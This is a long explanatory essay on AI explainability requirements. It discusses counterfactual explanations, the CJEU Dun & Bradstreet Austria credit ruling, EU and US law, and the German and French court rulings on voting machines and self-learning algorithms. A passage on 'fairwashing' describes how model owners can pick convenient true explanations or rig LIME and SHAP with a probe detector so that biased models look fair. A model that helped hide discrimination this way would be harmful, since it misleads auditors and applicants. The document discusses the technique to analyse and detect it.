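# What a requirement that AI decisions be understandable can mean when AI exceeds human expertise

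## What it could mean for an AI decision to be understandable

Computer systems that learn from data now make or recommend decisions about loans, medical treatment, bail and hiring, and many of them work in ways that nobody can follow step by step. Legislators, judges and safety researchers have responded with comprehensibility requirements, which are rules that permit the use of an AI decision only if a specified person can understand it in a specified sense. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong requirement supported by a committee of the British House of Lords in 2018. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. It was prepared to delay the use of deep neural networks, the large learned models behind most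 recent progress in AI, if this standard required it.

A requirement that AI decisions be understandable can mean several things, and the differences matter more as the systems improve. A system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best human experts, whether or not people can check the result. Hospitals and banks may want such a system because it finds what experts miss. A rule that an expert must understand every decision could block the decisions that made the system worth having. Without such a rule, wrong decisions may go through with nobody able to notice.

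### How, whether and who

Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted complications from pneumonia, and found that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Selbst and Barocas (2018) explain in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that asthma patients monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner, and received faster and more focused care. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that relied on it to choose whom to send home would have sent home asthma patients, who had done well only because doctors treated them as urgent.

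One question about such a prediction is how the system reached it. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the decision, in this case that the patient has asthma and the model lowered the risk score because of it. A second question is whether the decision is right, and here the explanation helps only a reader who already knows something about asthma. A third is which doctor, hospital or manufacturer must account for the decision, and perhaps pay, if the patient dies.

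People often settle one of these questions and leave the others open. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Their trust comes from clinical trials and from the institutions that run and judge them. The paper also imagines a simple, public algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the accepted factors and then cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Everybody could see how it works, and would trust it less as a result. American product liability law can settle who is responsible for a harm without an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without any court asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design.

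### Understandable to whom

An explanation that serves its intended audience well may be useless to everyone else. The person affected by a decision mostly wants to know whether to challenge it. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) distinguishes three aims an explanation can have: completeness, faithfulness to the system's actual computation, and interpretability, by which he means that the person affected can understand it. These aims conflict in the most complex systems. Zerilli defends putting interpretability first when the purpose is to assess whether a decision was justified, even if the explanation is then somewhat less complete and faithful.

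An expert user, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has a more pressing need for reasons that bear on the particular patient or applicant, because she must accept or reject the recommendation and is responsible for the result. A court needs reasons it can test against the law. Babic and colleagues observe that in American federal appeals, the reviewing judge looks for errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

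Auditors need to look at many decisions together, because some kinds of error and discrimination show up only in the aggregate, and even an honest explanation of a single decision would not reveal them. Developers want to understand the mechanism because they can change it. Selbst and Barocas describe an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture. A developer who learns this can find other photographs to train it on, but the owner of a misclassified husky can do little with the information.

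### Four standards on offer

A justification gives reasons for a decision so that someone can judge whether it is right. The reasons need not describe how the decision was made. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and afterwards defend the diagnosis by citing the rash's shape and position and the patient's recent travels. A colleague can assess that defence without knowing how the dermatologist reached the diagnosis, but must be able to follow the reasons, spot a false one, and notice when something important is missing. Noticing an omission is probably the hardest of these, because nothing in the stated reasons reveals it.

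A certificate is data supplied with an answer that lets a simple, trusted procedure confirm the answer. Suppose a computer reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and adds "83 × 97". Finding those factors takes some searching, but anyone with a pencil can multiply them to confirm the answer without knowing how the computer found them. Computer-checked proofs work the same way at a much larger scale. Somebody must still trust the checking procedure and understand the specification, which states exactly what the certificate is supposed to prove. Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss a closely related idea, theoretical guarantees, and give the example of encryption, which people rely on because of mathematical proofs. They call such guarantees the gold standard where both the problem and the solution can be fully formalised, but they think this is not possible in most cases.

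In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Each debater has an interest in exposing the other's false claims, so the judge needs only enough understanding to tell which objections are valid, not enough to work out the answer alone. This works only if false claims are harder to defend than to expose, even when both debaters are far more able than the judge.

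An audit trail is a record of inputs, system versions, actions and approvals from which someone can later reconstruct a decision. For human decisions, memory is usually a rough substitute, since one can ask a doctor months later why she made a diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that AI systems keep no such memory unless their designers provide for it. If they do, a system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. Such a record helps to establish what happened and who approved it, but even a complete record doesn't ensure that the decision was right.

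### Doing and checking

Many people who cannot solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a few minutes. They only need to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits one to nine. Because these rules fully define a correct solution, people can check a sudoku program's answer even if the program is far better at solving the puzzles than any human.

A mechanic might tell a car owner that the timing belt will fail within the year and needs replacing now. Most owners could neither make that judgement nor check it. If the owner replaces the belt, nobody will learn how long the old one would have lasted. The owner can confirm some details, such as the car's mileage and the maker's recommended replacement interval, but has to rely on the mechanic's reputation for the rest. Someone with a great many cars could instead use outcome testing, which means judging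 the mechanic by measured results over many cases rather than by understanding each piece of advice.

We therefore learn little about whether people can check a system's work from knowing that it is superhuman at the task. A system may far outperform every expert at a task like sudoku and still produce answers that people can easily check. But if a system is even slightly better than doctors at choosing treatments, they may be unable to check its choice for an individual patient. Most real tasks seem to combine parts that people can check with parts that they can't. For example, a doctor can verify the blood test behind a recommendation but not the weight the system gave it.

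### When a check is only a formality

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong decisions it lets through. A requirement is a formality if wrong decisions pass it about as often as right ones.

In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 800 are right. A reviewer reads the explanation attached to each decision and approves 95% of the right ones, or 760. If she also approves 90% of the wrong ones, or 180, about 81% of the 940 approved decisions are right, compared with 80% before her review. If she instead approves only 5% of the wrong ones, or 10, about 99% of the 770 approved decisions are right. She approves the same share of right decisions in both cases, so that share alone can't show whether her review is useful.

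In general, let *r* be the share of decisions that are right, *p* the share of right ones that pass, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then

probability that a passed decision is right = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a decision is right by *p*/*f*. The odds here start at 4 to 1. Passing the lax reviewer's check multiplies them by about 1.06, and passing the strict reviewer's check multiplies them by 19.

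By the same arithmetic, a check that is clearly worthwhile with a mediocre system may not be with an excellent one, even if the reviewer is just as sharp. Out of 1,000 decisions, the strict reviewer stops 190 wrong ones and rejects 40 right ones when the system is 80% accurate. When it is 99% accurate, she stops nine or ten wrong ones and rejects about 50 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

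Measuring *f* requires someone to know which decisions were wrong, which is easy for sudokus but not for timing belts. One can plant errors and count how many the reviewer misses, but it is hard to be sure that planted errors resemble the ones a superhuman system would make.

Explanations can easily become formalities. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Those who added "because I have to make copies" succeeded more often than those who gave no reason, even though everyone in the queue needed to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a queue is a casual setting. A court or a hospital should do better, but how much better needs to be measured.

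### Whether machines face a higher bar than people

The same authors object more broadly to demands for explanation, arguing that regulators and scholars hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. People can nearly always give reasons for a decision, but those reasons are not a direct record of the mental process behind it. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it. Prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, even when both try hard to be impartial. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

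Zerilli and colleagues do not conclude that human decisions are unacceptable, because they think practical decisions call for reasons given in terms of beliefs, aims and the weight of different factors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this level of description the intentional stance. A wiring diagram of the judge's brain would not help a litigant. Software that reports which factors counted for and against an applicant, and how heavily, already gives comparable reasons. Requiring an explanation of the inner workings as well could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them. Young (2022) reports a suggestion by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people insist on such explanations because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

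Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, turn a similar idea into a practical rule that an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a human to do so. They argue that a weaker rule would let people use software to avoid accountability, while a stronger one would cost money and reduce performance to produce explanations the law doesn't need. Explanations take up human time too. Newly qualified doctors must explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors need not, because they are less likely to make mistakes and their time is more valuable to patients. On this account, a decision-maker owes an explanation when the decision affects someone else, learning that it was mistaken would bring some benefit, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake.

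The group recommends parity "for the present", and the qualification matters. People often become suspicious and demand an explanation when an outcome looks odd. But when nobody knows what a right answer would look like, an odd outcome may be an error or the very insight people bought the system to get, so looking odd is no longer a reliable reason to demand an explanation.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but denies that this excuses opacity in machines. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and familiar from long experience. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. They may reach decisions in ways no human would and still give acceptable, human-sounding reasons, which would then hide the part of the process that ought to cause alarm.

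In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) discuss the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. We could explain this in terms of beliefs and aims by saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation is accurate enough, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash, which requires understanding the system's design. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can inspect and alter an algorithm in ways that nobody can inspect and alter a brain, and that this control brings more responsibility.

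The crash is a strong reason to give investigators and developers access to the design. It does not show that a pilot or a passenger must understand the design before each flight, so much of the argument for ordinary reasons still holds. Hill's objection is more serious, because it concerns the value of those reasons. If human reasons help listeners catch errors at all, it is partly because listeners know how people go wrong, and they have no such knowledge of a new kind of system. Zerilli and colleagues accept that much stricter regulation would probably be justified for AI that became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They do not extend this to explanation, because they say nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than humans. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued that algorithms often can be, at the level of design.

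### Reasons without transparency

Another group of philosophers and lawyers would stop asking how the system reached its decision. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. Popular explanation tools are meant to provide motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think they cannot. When a complex model refuses someone a loan, for example, a tool called LIME fits a much simpler formula that also refuses that applicant, then presents the formula's weights as the explanation. Another applicant would get different weights, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. A lender could instead replace the complex model with a simple one and describe that truthfully, but Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, warn that the replacement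 may be less accurate.

So they would ask for normative reasons. An algorithm that allocates organs needs a morally persuasive case for the resulting distribution, and a description of the computation cannot provide one. If the model is reliable and there is such a case, they think trust is warranted even if nobody can explain how the model works. The tendency of learned models to rely on proxies counts in favour of this view. If a lender's model uses the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation will mention the postcode, but the applicant will still not know what it stands in for or whether the refusal was correct.

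The main worry about relying on justifications is that good-sounding reasons can hide a bad process. Imagine a model that refuses applicants with credit scores below 650, but raises the cutoff to 700 for one district. Each refusal letter gives a sensible reason about risk and would satisfy a careful reader who saw only that letter. Defenders of justification can reply that someone should compare the letters. That is true, but it moves the job of checking from the applicant to an auditor. They can also say that any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false fact, a bad inference or an omission, which a competent reader could catch. This amounts to predicting that readers will rarely accept wrong decisions. The prediction is believable when the reader knows the subject at least as well as the system does, but much less so once the system knows more.

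Selbst and Barocas explain why a reader's knowledge can be insufficient by distinguishing inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so many and so entangled that no person can work through them from input to output. It is nonintuitive when a person can state the rule but doesn't know why it should hold. A simpler description solves the first problem but not the second. The asthma pattern was easy to reject because every doctor knows what asthma does to breathing. If the model had found that a history of skin cancer changed the outlook in pneumonia, a doctor could neither have dismissed the pattern as an accident of the data nor explained it.

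Some legal scholars would allow a model to use only factors whose connection with the outcome makes sense to people, at least where the model disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that this would discard true patterns that people could not have imagined, and that machine learning is most valuable for finding those patterns. People also accept false patterns that come with a good story. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had the snow behind them, and they suspect that the story would have sounded just as good the other way round.

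They would rather have developers document how they built a model: their aims and constraints, the alternatives they tried and dropped, and how the outputs feed into final decisions. A regulator or court could use this record to judge whether the developers took proper care. The record would not show whether the skin cancer pattern will hold for a doctor's next patient. To assess that, the hospital would have to follow its patients and count how often the pattern holds.

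## Explaining a credit refusal to the person refused

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. As the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had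 sent her a score and explained that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the score had been produced. The company sent nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again.

The Viennese court asked an expert what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the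 assessment used against her implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The court therefore asked the EU's highest court what "meaningful information" is, and whether CK must be able to verify it.

### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. However complex the computation, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The Court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it.

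The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The formula on the expert's list could therefore have been accurate without counting as one.

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not say that one such explanation is always enough. If the Viennese court confirms that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one used against her, the company must also explain why, which a counterfactual alone could hardly do.

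If a company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. So CK might receive only a short account, while an official who has seen more decides whether it is adequate. The Court left the dispute to the judges in Vienna, but its reading of the GDPR binds other national courts that face the same issue.

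### Related duties in Europe and the United States

The GDPR right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The Court had already read that condition broadly in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that a credit agency's score counts as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). A lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

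Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems on a list that includes credit scoring and recruitment, even if the decision is not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

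But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive already provides it for credit scoring. Under that article, a consumer can demand a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks. According to SmarterArticles, the consumer can also ask for human intervention and a review, and these provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

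The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to defer the main requirements for listed high-risk systems, including those on human oversight and logging, to 2 December 2027. EU legislators formally adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment does not change or defer Article 86, which therefore took effect on the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives that date as 2 August 2026.

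In practice it may protect almost nobody yet. If a high-risk system was on the market before the deferred rules begin, the amended Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts the operators of every listed system now in use, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also deferred. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, but for now a refused borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

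In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to specific reasons since the 1970s, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. Regulators can revise the regulation, but only Congress can repeal the duty to give reasons, because it is in the statute.

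An American notice might list "card balances too high" and "time in job too short" without saying by how much. A counterfactual gives amounts but may mention only one of these reasons. Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat both as explanations that highlight a few features of a case. They warn that such explanations give decision-makers unchecked power, much of it from choosing which features to highlight.

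### Finding a change that would have sufficed

To compute a counterfactual, a lender doesn't need to understand the model, only to run it. Software takes the applicant's file, makes altered copies, and feeds them to the model. It keeps the copies that the model approves and returns the one that differs least from the original. If *x* is the real file, *x′* an altered copy, *f* the model's score and *t* the pass mark, the task is to

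minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*,

where *d* measures how different the two files are. Because euros and years can't be added directly, a common choice is to divide each change by the amount that item typically varies between applicants, and then add up the results. There are usually far too many possible copies to try them all. Some programs therefore make random changes, keep the most promising copies, change those again, and so on. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that most methods therefore find a close alternative and not necessarily the closest.

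An invented applicant scores 560 when the pass mark is 600. The lender's model adds 10 points for each €1,000 less card debt and 20 for each extra year in her current job. In this example, time in a job typically varies by four years. The table shows three changes that would each have gained her the 40 points she needed, and how large each change looks under two assumptions about how much card debt typically varies.

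| Change to her file | Size if debt varies by €5,000 | Size if debt varies by €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 less card debt | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two more years in her job | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €2,000 less debt and one more year | 0.65 | 0.45 |

All three are true explanations of the refusal. The software reports the two years under the first assumption and the €4,000 under the second. If she has savings and is thinking of changing jobs, the first explanation suggests that she should turn down the new job and wait, while the second suggests that she could pay off the card this week and reapply. A programmer's choice of scale can leave her with the less useful explanation even if nobody is dishonest.

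Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions behind such advice. One is that different changes can be compared using only the spread of values in the training data, although that spread doesn't measure how difficult each change would be for this applicant. Another is that the model will stay the same, but the lender may well replace it within two years.

One remedy is to give her several explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that each method tends to do well on the criteria its designers chose, and recommends combining several methods to offer more varied explanations. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 widely used methods on 18 datasets. Our applicant would be better off with all three rows of the table, but a longer list is harder to read, and each additional row reveals more of a model that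 the lender may want to keep secret.

### True explanations of wrong scores

Lenders can go on using the software to find counterfactuals however capable their models become, even if the models are superhuman at predicting who will repay. As long as a model would approve some possible file, some change to a refused file would have led to approval. This is also true of a terrible model, or one that assigned every possible file a random score.

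Wrong refusals come with a counterfactual as reliably as right ones do, so the existence of a counterfactual is no evidence that the score is right. The requirement therefore works as a check on correctness only if the applicant can see from the explanation that something has gone wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much an applicant could learn from an explanation, assuming in her favour that her intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose she learns that she would have been approved with €50 more income a month. She thinks, rightly, that two such similar people should get the same answer, so the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the slightly richer applicant, in which case her own refusal is correct. They prove that when such a conflict arises, there is an error somewhere near her case, which is not enough to overturn her refusal. They reach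 similar results for LIME, which fits a simple formula around one decision, and for a method that looks for facts sufficient to determine the outcome.

Her intuitions may also be wrong. The same paper notes that a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise similar 18-year-old, and that a very high income can be a sign of irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default. A superhuman model would presumably find many more such exceptions, so a strange explanation would be weaker evidence of a mistake. She would still not suspect a wrong refusal if the explanation was ordinary, such as too much card debt.

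When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues separate that question from whether the lender, given her data, correctly judged her to be riskier than it was willing to accept. A lender can be right about the risk and still refuse someone who would have repaid in full.

The lender could give the applicant evidence that does not depend on her understanding of credit. It could train its model many times on the same data, varying arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose that this produces 100 equally good models, and that 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. If refusal is correct given her data, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. She could then reasonably ask the lender to look again. This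 evidence would stay useful as models improve, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If all 100 were trained on the same misleading records, they may all give the same wrong answer.

Górski thinks technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally and the customer learns nothing useful. He would read the right to explanation broadly, so that lenders owe a legal justification as well as a technical account. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so a lender would have to show that it based its refusal on such information.

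This would have given CK more to challenge than "equal weighting" did, since she could have asked why socio-demographic data should count at all. The justification alone would not be enough, because the GDPR also requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and Górski wants both. But it is unclear how a lender could justify a refusal if its model relied on a pattern that predicts default but that nobody can explain, like the imagined link between skin cancer and pneumonia.

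### Making a biased model look fair

A lender that can choose among true explanations can choose one that hides discrimination. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) report running ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method found no answer. Of the eight explanations they print, four change the applicant's age, and one of those also changes the applicant's sex. The other four change neither, and one of them changes only the entry for a bank account. A lender worried about an age discrimination claim could send that explanation without saying anything false.

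One applicant's case can't show how often lenders could do this, although Goethals and colleagues cite work in which including or excluding particular features was feasible for several datasets and models. A change of age in a counterfactual also doesn't prove that age affected the score, because some of the methods alter five or more items at once and the other changes may account for the different result.

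Researchers call the use of explanations to make an unfair model seem fair "fairwashing". A more elaborate form involves tampering with the system. LIME and a similar tool called SHAP work by feeding the model many artificial variations on a real applicant. These variations are often unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020, the model's owner adds a detector that recognises such cases. It sends real applicants to the biased model and artificial ones to a harmless substitute, so the tool describes the substitute.

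*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack on several datasets, including one of German credit applicants. The rigged models kept the discriminatory procedure and made similar predictions, but the explanation tools attributed those predictions to harmless features. The paper's test of explanation quality ranked the correct explanation above the manipulated ones every time. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no detection method can eliminate fairwashing in general. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations produced afterwards instead of inspecting the model itself.

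Selective explanation is probably the harder problem for a right like CK's. An authority that inspects a rigged system can find the detector, but a counterfactual that a lender picks for convenience is still true. Regulators could limit the lender's choice by fixing the method and the scale in advance. They could also require the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, which would let an applicant enter a limited number of altered files and see how the model responds. She could, for example, change only her sex and see whether the score changes.

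That would expose a model that uses sex directly, but not one that penalises career breaks, which are more common among women. To find such a pattern, someone has to compare the results of many men and women. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, observes that counterfactual methods are mostly meant to show one person how to get another outcome, not to audit a model for fairness.

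### Errors in the applicant's data

Defenders of the right to explanation can reply that these criticisms expect too much of it. A phone customer needs to be able to discover that a scoring company has confused her with somebody else, and to make it correct the mistake, but she should not have to audit the company for discrimination.

The Court's judgment supports much of this reply. The right of access under Article 15 must let people check that their data are correct and that companies process them lawfully. However, the Court treats access to the data and the explanation of the logic as separate parts of that right, and it considers the explanation mainly a means of contesting the decision. The two work best together, because an applicant can learn from a copy of her file that it contains a debt, and from the explanation that the debt led to the refusal.

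Suppose that €4,000 of the card debt in our applicant's file belongs to a stranger with the same name. The counterfactual about debt would lead her to the error, while the one about her job, though just as true, would lead her to wait two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recalls an old criticism of explanation rights, that even an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. With her file and what-if access, she could remove the false debt and see the score rise to 600. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender would then have little ground for refusing her, because refusing would mean doubting the model it relies on.

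An applicant can use this part of the right without understanding credit risk as well as the system does. She only has to know whether she owes the money. This part of the right might even matter more as models improve and make fewer mistakes themselves, because false data will then cause a larger share of the wrong refusals.

An applicant who is refused credit can correct only the information she is able to check. She knows her debts and her date of birth, but she has no way to confirm a figure that a company has inferred from thousands of her card payments, or an estimate of how reliably people at her address pay their bills. If models improve because they use data like these, applicants will be able to check less and less of what counts against them.

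## Voting machines and self-learning algorithms: when courts made understanding a condition of use

A company that has explained a credit score to CK may go on scoring people. Two constitutional courts were stricter, ruling that public authorities may not use a machine that is not understood. The German ruling, from 2009, concerns voting computers, and the French one, from 2018, concerns algorithms that revise their own rules.

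### The voting computers of 2005

Roughly two million Germans in five states voted on computers in the parliamentary election of 2005. *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), describes the machines, which came from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper and checked their entries on a small display. The machine stored the votes on a removable memory module and kept no paper copy. At the end of election day, it added up the votes and printed the totals.

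Polling staff could compare the number of votes on the printout with the number of people who had voted, which would catch lost votes but not switched ones. If 800 people voted at a polling station and faulty software moved 40 votes from one party to another, the printout would still show 800 votes. Staff could read the memory module again, but they would get the same false figures.

Two complainants asked for a new election wherever authorities had used the machines. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Constitutional Court about tests on a very similar Dutch model. After brief training, a person with modest technical knowledge could swap one of the Dutch machine's memory chips in under five minutes, and altered software could work correctly in a test election. The machines displayed a checksum, a number meant to prove that they contained the approved software.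 One complainant pointed out that the installed software calculated this number, so a manipulated program could display the expected one.

The interior ministry and the Bundestag, the German parliament, relied on expert testing. A federal technical institute had examined a sample machine, the ministry had approved the model, and the manufacturer had declared that the machines it delivered were identical to the sample. Local authorities stored the machines separately, which made a coordinated attack harder. The ministry said that no single measure was perfect but that together they gave very broad protection. The Bundestag added that as technology advances, people may presume that a system works if specialists have examined it before use. Most people treat lifts and medicines this way. Nobody had produced evidence that a machine had miscounted.

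### What a citizen must be able to check

The Constitutional Court ruled against the machines anyway. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It derived this requirement from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. It reasoned that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is also the citizens' task.

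Official testing, seals, secure storage and criminal penalties could not make up for the missing check. The Court thought that publishing the source code would contribute little, since only specialists can evaluate code and they would do so long before election day. It also noted that falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while a single software error can affect every machine that runs the program.

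The Court wanted the check to let citizens rule out or correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. Even a machine that counts perfectly does not let citizens refute suspicion if they have only the ministry's assurance that the count is correct.

The judgment is strict, but it does not require anyone to understand a voting computer. The Court was willing to accept a machine that prints each vote on paper, provided that the voter can check the paper before finally casting the vote and officials then collect it for a possible recount. It was also willing to accept scanners that read hand-marked ballots. In both cases, citizens can read and count the paper votes without knowing how the machine works. The Court left open whether other techniques might also be acceptable.

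So ordinary citizens must be able to carry out the check without expert knowledge. If they cannot, the authorities may not use the machine, however well it performs and even if experts understand it.

The Court declared the ordinance on voting machines and the use of the Nedap models unconstitutional, but it let the 2005 election result stand. It said that nothing indicated the machines had malfunctioned and that the possible effect on the make-up of parliament was marginal at most. One complainant had argued that he should not have to prove a different result, because the machines had removed any means of proving one. He had a point, because without an independent record, the absence of signs of error is weak evidence that there was none. The Court gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place than to the uncertain effect on its make-up.

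The court also upheld the statute that permits voting machines, because it does not rule out machines with a paper record. Even so, 2005 was the last national (Bundestag) election in which authorities could use the machines, according to *Voting machines*, a page from Germany's federal returning officer.

### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to make more kinds of decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes before they take effect. They were especially worried about self-learning algorithms, arguing that if an algorithm can rewrite the rules it applies, the authority no longer knows which rules it used to decide.

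The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but read strict conditions into it. The Council reasoned that the law lets an authority assess a person's situation by algorithm only according to rules and criteria the authority has set in advance. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. It may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. A judge reviewing the case can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.

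In CK's case, a trade secret could at most limit the explanation she received. But a French authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would breach a protected secret.

The Council also held that the authority must have sufficient command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm processed her case. An authority therefore may not, the Council concluded, base a decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

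A housing office might use an algorithm that adjusts its criteria every night based on the latest cases. On Tuesday the algorithm refuses a woman who earns €1,450 a month. By Friday, when she asks why, it would accept her. No official chose Tuesday's criteria, and perhaps none ever saw them. The office could comply by having staff review each revision before it takes effect and by keeping the version used in her case.

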